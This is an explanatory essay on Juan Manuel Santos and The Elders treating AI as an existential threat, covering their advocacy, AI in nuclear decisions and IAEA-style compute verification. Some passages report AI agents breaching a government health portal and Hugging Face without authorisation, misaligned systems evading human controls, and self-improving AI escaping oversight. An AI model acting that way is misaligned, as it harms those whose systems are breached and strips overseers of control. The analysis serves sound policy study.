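# Juan Manuel Santos and The Elders on AI as an existential threat

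## Who Santos and The Elders are, and how AI joined their list of threats

Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, has chaired The Elders since November 2024. Nelson Mandela founded the group of independent former leaders and rights advocates in 2007. The Elders say that "ungoverned AI", meaning artificial intelligence developed without binding public rules, endangers all humanity, as do the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. They call anything that puts all humanity at risk an "existential threat", which is a looser use of the term than is usual in academic writing, where it mostly refers to human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

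The Elders did not include AI among the three existential threats in their five-year strategy of January 2023. They called it an existential threat a few months later, but did not decide on a programme of work about it until October 2025.

### Santos before and after 2019

Santos began as a diplomat and journalist, spending eight years at the newspaper *El Tiempo*, and later served as minister of trade, of finance and of defence. He was elected president in 2010 and re-elected in 2014. The Elders' official biography, *Juan Manuel Santos*, says that he made peace through dialogue the first priority of his inaugural address, and that in September 2012 he announced formal negotiations with the FARC, the guerrilla army the Colombian state had been fighting for about half a century. Their talks in Havana lasted four years and ended in late 2016. The Nobel Committee gave Santos that year's peace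 prize for his "resolute efforts" to end the war.

Santos joined The Elders in January 2019 and worked mainly on conflict and climate. In August 2022 he travelled to Ukraine with Ban Ki-moon, the former UN Secretary-General, to meet President Zelenskyy. On 31 October 2024 The Elders announced that he would succeed Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, as chair. Robinson had held the post since 2018, following Desmond Tutu and Kofi Annan. In the announcement, Santos recalled Mandela telling him nearly thirty years earlier that Colombia would never take off without peace.

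That announcement does not mention AI. Santos has no technical background in AI, and his case for being heard on it rests on having governed a country and negotiated with an enemy. That experience fits the way The Elders have come to describe the problem. On their AI programme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, they attribute the crisis in AI governance to failures of political leadership and international cooperation, and deny that the challenge is a technical one.

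The Elders released their first statement on AI in 2023 and their open letter in February 2024, when Robinson was chair and Santos was one of several signatories. Santos has spoken as chair only since November 2024.

### Moral standing without formal power

Mandela hoped that the members' experience and moral courage would let them rise above the "parochial concerns of nation, race and creed". The group is legally The Elders Foundation, a charity in England and Wales with a secretariat in London. The Elders are its trustees and directors and meet as a board twice a year. The group had eleven active members at the end of 2025, including Robinson, Graça Machel of Mozambique (the deputy chair), Helen Clark of New Zealand, Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway and Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico.

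The Elders' main tool is access, though they also publish statements, give interviews and work with think tanks and campaign groups that lack their contacts. Members meet presidents and ministers in private, where they can offer advice or carry messages that officials would rather not hear in public. In September 2024, for instance, Robinson and Santos met President Pezeshkian of Iran in New York and urged nuclear restraint. Earlier that year, according to *Long-View Leadership for Long-Term Threats* (2025), the group's review of 2024, members encouraged Brazil's finance minister to invite a climate scientist to a meeting of G20 finance ministers, and he did. The effect of this kind of work is rarely clearer than that. More often, the group writes that its advocacy "contributed" to a decision that many others were also pushing for, and outsiders can do little to check how much it mattered.

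The Elders have no formal power. They cannot vote at the UN, sign a treaty or penalize a government that ignores them. But their standing is high and their position unusual. When three of them spoke at a UN conference on Israel and Palestine in July 2025, they were the only speakers who did not represent a state.

In *Learning from History, Leading for the Future* (2026), The Elders' review of 2025, chief executive Alistair Fernie reported a comment heard often that year: that moral authority "doesn't work when leaders don't respect wisdom and moral authority". Others said that the world needed the group's moral voice more than ever, and Fernie saw truth in both remarks. The first is especially relevant to AI, because the governments and companies with the most influence over the technology are few and have strong competitive reasons not to listen.

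### A strategy with three threats

The Elders published *Strategy 2023-2027* in January 2023, warning in the announcement that "we are approaching a precipice." They presented its priorities at that year's unveiling of the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic measure of global danger. The strategy set up programmes on three existential threats: the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. A fourth programme dealt with conflict, which the group regards as a threat in itself and one that makes the others more likely.

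In early 2023, The Elders had no programme on AI. They discussed it in the chapter on nuclear weapons, alongside hypersonic missiles and cyber capabilities, as a new technology that leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis and so makes nuclear war by accident or miscalculation more likely. In the chapter on pandemics, they warned of engineered pathogens but attributed that danger to advances in biotechnology and did not link it to AI.

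The group reissued *Strategy 2023-2027* twice without changing this. The February 2024 and March 2025 revisions both list the same three threats and keep the same sentence about decision time, which was still the only reference to AI in the March 2025 revision. By then The Elders had been calling AI an existential threat in public for well over a year. They did make other changes in that revision, updating the list of members and renaming the climate programme "climate and nature crisis".

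People who work on existential risk noticed the strategy quickly. In a handful of online comments in early 2023, members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, welcomed it as support for their priorities from well outside their own circle. Some wondered whether "precipice" referred to *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, and one asked whether the movement could reach The Elders' wealthy supporters. The strategy did resemble the movement's thinking in how it grouped the threats and appealed to future generations, but it left out AI, which many in the movement rank as the gravest danger.

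The Elders soon addressed this omission publicly. In mid-2023 they declared that, without proper global regulation, the pace of progress in AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", and they called for a new international body to manage it.

### The open letter of February 2024

On 15 February 2024, The Elders (2024) published an open letter to world leaders with the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies and is best known for its March 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months. The two organisations timed the new letter for a year when half the world's adults faced elections, and ahead of the UN's Summit of the Future that September.

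The signatories' complaint was that leaders "seek short-term fixes over long-term solutions". What they wanted instead they called long-view leadership: the determination to resolve hard problems and not merely manage them, the wisdom to decide on evidence, and the humility to listen to the people affected. They set out five principles. Leaders should

1. think beyond the electoral cycle and deliver for present and future generations;
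2. accept that lasting answers take compromise and collaboration;
3. show compassion for all people, with policies that respect equal dignity and rights;
4. uphold the international rule of law, with transparency and accountability;
5. commit to a hopeful view of humanity's shared future and not play on its divided past.

These principles are too general to produce an AI policy on their own, and few politicians would reject them. The signatories also made four practical requests, one for each threat. They asked governments to agree how to finance the move to clean energy, restart arms control talks, finish a fair treaty on pandemics, and begin setting up international governance that would direct AI towards good ends and keep it from becoming "a runaway risk". The AI request was the vaguest of the four, since it called only for a start and included no institution, deadline or rule. By comparison,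 the pandemic treaty was already under negotiation and arms control had decades of precedent.

They were also more careful about the danger. Directly after warning that some of the threats endanger life on earth, they wrote that "we do not yet know how significant the emerging risks" of AI will be. That is a clear step back from the 2023 statement, in which The Elders called unregulated AI an existential threat without any such reservation. A likely reason is the breadth of the coalition, since climate campaigners and peace negotiators had to be able to sign the same text as AI researchers. Pressure from the co-publisher, the Future of Life Institute, seems less likely, given its own record. *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* has a subtitle on the institute's website that puts "ungoverned AI" level with the other three threats, so a reader who saw only the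 heading would miss the doubt in the text.

Robinson signed as chair and Santos as a member, along with Ban Ki-moon, then deputy chair. Signatories from outside the group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in AI and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Mohamed ElBaradei, the former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material and sites, also signed. Other signatories were the former British prime minister Gordon Brown, the astronomer Martin Rees, the climate activist Vanessa Nakate and the musicians Annie Lennox and Peter Gabriel. The Congolese surgeon and Nobel laureate Denis Mukwege signed as an outsider and became an Elder a month later.

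Published counts of the letter's signatures differ. In their review of 2024, The Elders wrote that nearly 4,000 "global leaders, experts, and public figures" had signed. The institute's public counter stood at only 2,672 in September 2026, well over a year later, although the letter was still open for signature. The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* gives a third figure of over 150 leaders, experts and public figures from nearly 60 countries. This probably covers only the prominent names, with members of the public making up the rest. The institute's counter is the safer figure for the total, and the figure of nearly 4,000 is not a reliable count of leaders and experts. By either total, the letter has far fewer signatures than the institute's 2023 call for a pause, which has more than 31,000, or its 2025 statement against building superintelligence,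 which has more than 134,000.

### From a campaign theme to a programme

For the next year and a half, The Elders included AI in their campaigning but not in their formal programmes. Members promoted long-view leadership at the Munich Security Conference, the Skoll World Forum in Oxford and the UN. The Elders also made a series of films with the Future of Life Institute, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell was the expert on AI.

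Part of the money came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which had already helped pay for developing the 2023 strategy. Its grant record, *Leadership on Existential Threats*, shows an award of $258,871 for the year from 12 March 2024. The grant began after the open letter and paid for the events and publicity that followed it. The project description lists four existential threats, including AI, although the strategy it was meant to advance had three at the time.

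In his first message as chair, dated January 2025, Santos named the climate and nature crisis, nuclear weapons, "unregulated AI" and pandemics as dangers that could do "catastrophic, irreparable damage" if leaders did not work together. AI also became a larger part of The Elders' pandemics programme during 2025, when Helen Clark and other public figures signed a statement warning that AI could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen.

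The formal change came out of a mid-term review of the strategy. In July 2025 Santos, Machel, Zedillo and Clark met in Morocco with outside experts and members of the Advisory Council, the individuals, trusts and foundations that advise the group. They concluded that the strategy was still sound but needed some refinement. The full board agreed when it met in London that October, and added AI as a fifth programme. Its reasons were that the group had already done some work on AI and that the subject fitted its focus on threats that need better leadership and cooperation. Fernie called this the biggest decision of the review. The board postponed setting the programme's objectives until its first meeting of 2026.

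October 2025 is therefore the best date for the programme's creation, although public work under its name began only the following spring. In January 2026 The Elders' web page about their work still listed only the original three threats, plus conflict. Santos and four other Elders joined eleven outside experts, including Bengio and Russell, in a call to action, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, on 27 March 2026 (the date is from Africa Science News' *Mandela's Legacy in Action*). The Elders ended it by thanking the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for supporting their work on AI, without giving a sum. A podcast with the magazine *Foreign Policy* and the Future of Life Institute, The Elders' *ProHuman*, accompanied the programme's launch, and in one episode Santos interviewed a specialist on international safety standards. In July, Santos spoke of a dedicated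 AI programme when he addressed a meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican.

The programme has three priorities. The Elders want governments to take responsibility for protecting people from AI and to work towards a global body that sets norms. They want governments to cooperate with one another, with companies and with the poorer countries that now have little say. They also want international law to govern military AI, including a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The programme page gives nuclear and biological weapons that AI makes more dangerous as examples of existential threats, which are close to the group's concerns before it had an AI programme. The Elders went further in September 2026, writing in a set of principles for leaders that AI "must never control humans".

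The Elders have since added AI to their standard description of themselves. In *We are recruiting*, a job advertisement of 8 October 2026, they describe themselves as working on four existential threats, the fourth being artificial intelligence.

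## Why Santos and The Elders call AI an existential threat

Santos has made his case about AI in a short written comment in January 2024, a speech in Washington a year later and a speech at the Vatican in July 2026. He talks mostly about nuclear weapons and trust. Other ways AI might cause a catastrophe, such as engineered pathogens or systems that nobody can switch off, appear mainly in texts he signed with others.

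### From "potential risks" to human control

The comment and the Washington speech were both responses to the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents a human-made catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other Manhattan Project-era scientists, created the Clock in 1947. Its Science and Security Board sets the time after consulting a group of sponsors that includes nine Nobel laureates, according to the press release *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025). When Santos cites the Clock, he is citing the opinion of a well-informed panel, because the board sets the time by judgement rather than by calculating a probability, and one second does not correspond to any amount of risk.

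In January 2024, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board kept the Doomsday Clock at 90 seconds to midnight. Santos responded in *Collective resolve can steer humanity towards a better future*, which lists "the potential risks of artificial intelligence" among the unprecedented threats to human survival, along with pandemics, nuclear arms and climate change. AI is the only threat described as "potential". The Spanish version refers simply to the risks associated with AI, so an editor may have added the word. Neither version explains why AI is on the list.

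Santos, by then chair of The Elders, gave two reasons on 28 January 2025, at the unveiling of the Doomsday Clock's new setting of 89 seconds to midnight. In *Every second counts*, he first discussed the climate crisis, which he called a "force multiplier" for every other threat, and infectious disease. He then linked AI to misinformation, saying that distrust was rising largely because people were making malicious and reckless use of technologies that nobody yet fully understands. He also said that states were bringing on "automated warfare" by building AI into military systems, in a world of deep rivalries and more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. He complained that AI was advancing faster than governments' ability to govern it, even after UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, their agreement on digital technology, in September 2024.

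Santos did not explain how automated warfare would lead to nuclear war, and a listener could easily have imagined machines launching the missiles. Herb Lin, a Stanford security scholar and member of the board who shared the stage with him, asked a more specific question: how and when should AI support a decision on nuclear use, if at all, even if a human always makes the final decision?

That May, Santos told an audience at Stanford that nuclear war had been the Clock's only criterion through the 1990s, and that AI was among the threats added since. He still treated AI as one of several threats, and wanted world leaders to sit down together to "avoid nuclear war, control climate change, regulate AI, and more", as the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Santos* reports.

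Santos came much closer to Lin's question in July 2026, when he addressed an assembly of Nobel laureates at the Vatican on AI and nuclear war. He started with the nuclear danger without AI: arms control between the United States and Russia had broken down, China was expanding its arsenal quickly, and leaders were making open nuclear threats while the public, which had once marched in the hundreds of thousands for disarmament, barely noticed. AI, he said, brought "additional unpredictability". Nuclear states might accept in general terms that humans should control these weapons, but they did not understand well enough what happens as they build AI into nuclear command and control, and no existing nuclear agreement takes account of it. He said the risk of losing "meaningful human control" over "civilisation-ending weapons" grows as leaders rely more on AI inputs.

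By the time Santos spoke at the Vatican, an argument had replaced the hedge of 2024. That argument is narrower than the phrase "existential threat" suggests, because most of what he said about AI and human survival depends on the existence of nuclear weapons.

### Four routes to catastrophe

Between them, Santos and the groups he has signed with describe four ways AI could put all humanity at risk. AI advice could erode human control over nuclear decisions. AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Falsehoods produced or spread with AI could destroy the trust that cooperation needs. And AI systems could escape human control.

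Santos does not mention AI-assisted biological weapons in any of the three texts. At the 2025 unveiling, another speaker, the public health specialist Suzet McKinney, raised the malicious use of AI in biological research. The Elders do name such weapons on their programme page. The fear is that few people who might want to start a pandemic know how, and a capable AI model could teach them. There is some evidence that AI could provide this knowledge. In Semana's *La superinteligencia y las agendas detrás del apocalipsis* (2026), the Colombian columnist Camilo De Guzmán recounts that the AI company Anthropic had found people using its model for biological research that they presented as science but that could have helped towards a weapon. The company admitted that it had trouble telling what its users intended. Even with the knowledge, an attacker would still have to grow the pathogen and spread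 it.

The argument that AI threatens humanity through falsehood and distrust is more Santos's own, and it fits his experience of negotiating with a guerrilla army for four years. At Stanford he described dialogue as learning why the other side thinks as it does, which is hard if neither side can believe what it sees and hears. *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the broader Global Nobel Laureates Assembly declaration that he signed at the Vatican, states that truth depends on facts and trust on truth, and that without trust governments will not talk, verify or hold back.

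This is the least direct of the four, because falsehoods would make it harder for governments to deal with dangers that could wipe people out, but would not do so by themselves. Santos says the climate crisis has a similar effect. Governments can also sometimes cooperate without trust. The American and Soviet governments deeply distrusted each other but still signed arms control treaties, relying on verification to make up for it. Santos does not estimate how much of today's distrust comes from AI, and much of it predates current systems.

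Santos's own statements stop short of warning that AI could escape human control. When he said in 2025 that AI was racing ahead of people's ability to govern it, he was talking about slow rule-making, and "human control" in the Vatican speech means control over warheads. The laureates' declaration goes further and says that nobody should start fully automated "recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor and halt it. In this process, AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. The worry is that this could produce systems more capable than the people supervising them, with aims those people did not choose and could no longer correct. The Elders' programme page does not mention this, but their September 2026 principles for leaders say that AI must never control humans.

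Writing in Semana, De Guzmán describes misalignment, in which a system takes unauthorised steps to finish its task. He finds it especially worrying once models can improve themselves and evade human controls. He treats two incidents from June and July 2026 as warnings. OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got into an Australian government health data portal without authorisation and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both incidents were failures of control, but they were far from a threat to humanity. The larger fear depends on agents being able to improve themselves and resist being switched off, and breaking into a website does not show either ability.

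### A launch order that is human in form only

Santos condensed his nuclear argument into a couple of sentences. Two specialist articles help clarify its steps, and one of them is hostile to most talk of AI and nuclear war.

Satellites and radars provide the first warning of a possible missile attack, and software helps to sort their signals. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a US group, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to use AI in this work to handle more information faster. Kimball spoke at the same Vatican assembly as Santos.

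The AI system then uses the signals to assess whether an attack is likely under way, where it came from and where it is aimed. It is hard to know how far to trust that assessment. No country has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so every such alarm to date has been false, and developers have no real attack on which to train or test a system. Kimball adds that AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong.

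The assessment then reaches a leader who has very little time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the sceptical article of the pair, puts the traditional window for verifying an incoming strike and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons cut that to under ten minutes because they steer around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. Advisers may also give the leader a menu of responses drawn up by an algorithm. Kimball fears that such menus will leave out the more creative options that people would have thought of. These might include waiting for a second source or telephoning the other capital.

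Finally the leader decides, under severe stress and subject to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. The order satisfies any rule that requires a human to make the decision. But to decide differently, the leader would have needed a reason to doubt the assessment and enough time to investigate it. A leader who had neither contributed little to the decision beyond formally approving it.

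AI could also reduce the danger, a possibility Santos does not discuss. It might sort information faster, which would restore some of the time lost to faster missiles, and a good system might recognise a false alarm that tired officers would miss. Whether AI advice raises or lowers the danger depends on its error rates, which outsiders cannot see, and on how much officers defer to it. Santos's fear that the risk grows with reliance on AI is reasonable, but nobody has measured whether it does.

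### Would any government hand over the decision?

A guest commentary published in AI Frontiers in June 2026 responds to a widespread fear about AI in nuclear decisions. Researchers at King's College London had found that language models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. Concern about AI in nuclear decisions had also helped persuade the *Bulletin* to move the Doomsday Clock again, to 85 seconds to midnight. The commentator thinks such studies put machines in a position no government will ever give them.

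States have several reasons not to let AI launch nuclear weapons. An AI system with that authority would have to withstand an enemy feeding it false data, which current systems do badly. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. The commentator gives more weight to politics. Leaders trust their own judgement, and would no more let a machine decide on nuclear war than let it pick a Supreme Court justice. In a democracy, proposing the idea would end careers. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the power to launch, and he does not want to share it.

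On this view, armed forces also have little use for AI in nuclear war. They want it for conventional fighting, where targets move and hide, and where there can be many of them. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners choose them in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

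Santos could accept nearly all of this. He told the laureates that nuclear states recognise the importance of human control, and his worry is the advice the human receives. His 2025 phrase "automated warfare" invited the objection, but he mostly avoids it in the Vatican speech.

One part of the commentary does bear on his argument, the claim that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That is probably true of leaders who have already formed a judgement, but in the sequence above, the machine's assessment arrives first and the leader's view forms around it. The commentary itself contains good evidence for this. Leaders in a crisis tend to "lock in" on the first ideas raised, and some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the early days and were dropped only because there was time to reconsider. AI-generated fakes have already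 misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. If a fake image can fool a president on an ordinary day, an official assessment with a number attached could mislead one in an emergency.

The two sides also disagree about whether armed forces are putting AI into nuclear command. Santos and Kimball say they are, but neither names a system. AI Frontiers says militaries are spending their money elsewhere, and the Chinese requests are the best evidence either side offers. The requests are far from conclusive, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear work. But if AI Frontiers is right, the loss of control Santos describes is further off than he implied.

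The commentator thinks AI is making it more likely that humans will start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that shorten the time to decide. Kimball mentions another possibility, that autonomous weapons aimed with AI could hit an opponent's nuclear infrastructure during a conventional war and provoke a nuclear reply. He says India made an attack of this sort in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives no details. These dangers exist even if AI has no role in launch decisions, and the existing promises do little about them. Biden and Xi's understanding covers only who makes the final decision, and Kimball points out that states have not even agreed on what keeping a human in the loop means.

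### Present harms and the word "existential"

Another criticism of The Elders' language is that politicians busy preventing the end of the world may neglect the people whom AI is hurting now. The classic statement of this view is from November 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), some of the few civil society groups invited to the summit urged governments not to focus narrowly on "frontier" models, the most capable systems of the day. They pointed to software that sets workers' pay, decides who gets benefits and identifies people at borders and in schools, and to a decade of evidence of discrimination and other harm. They did not dismiss future dangers, but argued that a society without the laws and regulators to deal with current problems would be unprepared for them.

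The complaint came back in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that AI could kill everyone. The post drew more than 90 million views within a day. Two days later, the Catalan newspaper Ara's *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026) said that while some debate how to avoid the apocalypse, another, "low-intensity" extinction has already begun. Semana's columnist, De Guzmán, was instead suspicious of the leading laboratories' motives. When their heads began to ask for a coordinated slowdown, critics suspected them of wanting rules so costly that only the biggest firms could comply, while De Guzmán guessed that they wanted protection from liability. He still called the risks real, and his suspicion does not fit The Elders well, since they sell no AI and blame much of the problem on the few private companies that drive its development.

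The Elders respond to the complaint about attention by raising existential threats and other harms together. Their programme page lists lost jobs, inequality, misinformation, environmental damage and more lethal wars in the same sentence as "existential threats such as AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons". This has helped them gather allies. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford, signed both the 2023 communique and The Elders' call to action of March 2026. Bengio and Russell, who are known for their warnings about losing control of AI, also signed the call to action.

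The alliance also has a substantive basis, because some present harms feed the larger dangers. Misinformation weakens the trust that Santos worries about, and deadlier conventional war gives nuclear states more occasions to escalate. The communique's point about preparation also applies, since a government that cannot make a company explain how its software rejects a benefit claim is unlikely to do better with a system that could help design a pathogen.

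The list is weaker than it looks, however, as an argument that AI is an existential threat. It carefully applies "existential" only to the weapons, but The Elders also use the word for ungoverned AI as a whole. In that loose sense, mass unemployment or inequality could qualify too, because either might affect nearly everyone, though neither would end civilisation. Readers may then think that solid evidence about jobs or data centres strengthens the case for catastrophe, when it has no bearing on whether a president would believe a false alarm. Each route needs its own evidence and its own policy, yet The Elders call AI-enabled biological weapons an existential threat without mentioning them in any of their programme's three priorities.

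## The proposed remedy: international rules modelled on nuclear arms control

The Elders made their first proposal for governing AI in Seoul, where their board met at the end of May 2023. They issued a statement as the meeting closed (Zedillo, *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*), almost certainly on Wednesday 31 May. *The Elders stress intergenerational collaboration in addressing global challenges* (Kwon, 2023) covered the end of the visit on a Wednesday, and *Members of The Elders to discuss risks to global security* (Connaught Telegraph, 2023), published on 6 June, put the meeting in the previous week. The Elders noted with alarm a warning from the Center for AI Safety, signed by heads of AI companies the day before the statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a single sentence.

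The Elders wanted "a new global architecture" for AI, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because they said no existing agency had the necessary mandate and expertise. They argued that the industry could not regulate itself, and that uncoordinated national laws or the permissive approach governments had taken to the internet would be inadequate for AI.

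They also suggested that, as a first step, a country or group of countries ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. The commission, a panel of 34 jurists who prepare conventions for governments to negotiate, helped to create the International Criminal Court. Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of the court at the General Assembly in 1989, the commission finished its draft in 1994, governments adopted a treaty in 1998, and the court came into being in 2002. At that pace, an AI agency requested in 2023 would open in 2036.

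The Elders made the proposal as a group. Santos was in Seoul and signed as one of eleven Elders, but the words quoted in the statement are Robinson's, and Santos has no known plan of his own for an AI agency. The Elders' programme page quotes him as saying that nothing about AI's development is inevitable, but that remark also appears word for word in the joint call to action of March 2026.

### The nuclear bargain, part by part

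Under the NPT, most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA, founded eleven years before the treaty, promotes peaceful uses and checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

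Robinson told Kwon that in the AI version, countries that are affected by AI but not responsible for it should benefit through fairer digital access. That covers what poorer countries would receive but not what they would give up. Under the NPT, the states that get help have renounced nuclear weapons, which some of them could have built. Few poor countries could train a frontier model, so their promise not to would make little difference to anyone's safety. The restraint would have to come mainly from the United States and China, and the NPT let both keep their nuclear weapons.

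*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, includes a more developed version of the bargain called "Chips for Peace". Member states would regulate frontier developers at home, share AI's benefits widely, and together deny essential inputs such as advanced chips to states that stay out. This gives poorer countries a reason to join, but it also makes them depend on a club of rich ones, which is an old complaint about the NPT.

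Nuclear inspection starts with a state declaring what nuclear material it has and where. The IAEA follows that material through each plant, and inspectors then visit to check the records against what is there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists cameras, environmental samples and satellite images among the IAEA's other tools (2026). Under an AI treaty, governments would declare their large data centres, the chips inside them and the biggest training runs, and inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for anything the treaty prohibits.

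The IAEA does these checks mainly in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, where the leading developers are, but an exact copy of the IAEA's system would send inspectors almost everywhere except those two countries.

Enforcement is harder still. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself. Its board reports states it finds in breach to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006, and the Council can order sanctions. But each of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear powers the NPT recognises, has a veto. The United States and China could each block any action against itself over AI. The Elders did not say in 2023 who would enforce their treaty.

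### What inspectors would count

Four weeks after the Seoul statement, Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, published the best-known case against the model, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023). It responded to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had both backed an agency like the IAEA. Afina and Lewis's main objection was that nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that routine inspections can detect, while AI is essentially software. AI also has uses everywhere and spreads easily once developers release it openly. They concluded that IAEA-style verification would not work.

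However, training a frontier model requires a very large number of advanced chips, which are scarce and which few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. An agency could register every AI chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre, much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

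The difficulty is deciding how many chips are too many. The IAEA uses "significant quantities", roughly the amount of material that could make one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235. Those figures are fairly stable because they depend on physics. In a policy brief, the Peace Research Center Prague (PRCP, 2024) calls the equivalent for computing power a "moving target" because it depends on how good the algorithms are.

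An example shows how far the target can move. Suppose a treaty restricts training runs of 10²⁶ operations, the line above which California's law on frontier AI applies. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it works at 40% of capacity. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the calculation is

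10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If researchers then find methods that reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, about 3,200 chips are enough. Even without better methods, a violator willing to wait could finish the original run on 3,200 chips in 900 days. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are.

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A tenfold cut takes about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. If progress continued at those rates, the whole training run would fit on one chip in nine or ten years at the slowest, or two and a half at the fastest. *The Closing Window* concludes that if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through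 computing power would probably become infeasible.

The sites become hard to detect long before that. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and the cooling equipment distinguishes them from other buildings. A site with 32,000 chips is well above that threshold, but one with 3,200 is well below it.

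### How far verification research answers the critics

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an inspectorate's work into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on training falls. They expect monitoring to stay feasible because inspectors watch each chip and can, as a last resort, have the whole site's power cut. Tracking new chips also stays feasible while only a handful of factories can make them.

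The research group Epoch AI has located the sites of 15% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities and used public sources. It has traced more than three quarters of the chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions still have no known owner. Even 300,000 chips would be enough for nine training runs of the size in the example, or more than ninety with the better methods.

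If an agency controls the supply of new chips, it only has to search for those sold before the agreement began, but that stock grows every year without a register. This is the strongest practical argument against going through the International Law Commission, because a treaty that took thirteen years might come too late for chip counting to be useful.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection of data centres as possible today, though it takes a lot of staff and cannot be continuous. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would add permanent on-site checks and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. The drafters note that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance. Chips that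 securely report their own location would reduce the work of inspection, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that they were at least two years away.

Rival governments would also have to trust the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check the data entering and leaving a data centre without a processor that both sides trust. The physicist Karen Hallberg said at the Vatican assembly in July 2026 that AI itself could help monitor international commitments, according to Inter Press Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026).

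None of this stops better algorithms from reducing the number of chips someone needs to cheat. One response is to restrict research on algorithms, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that laboratories comply. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and it would go further than the IAEA, which accounts for uranium but does not monitor physicists' ideas.

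Afina and Lewis were therefore too sweeping about training, where inspection could probably work for some years, but they were right about finished models. Once someone has copied or released a model, inspectors cannot recall it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems and do not consider consumer chips, so their research leaves out much of what governments would argue about.

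### Other models, and the lack of shared fear

Afina and Lewis's second objection was that governments had less motive to regulate AI than they had to control nuclear weapons. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, and deep fear of nuclear war drove governments to create the IAEA and the NPT. In 2023, there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* makes the same point, while urging more work on how AI could cause such a catastrophe. The evidence has grown since then, but AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

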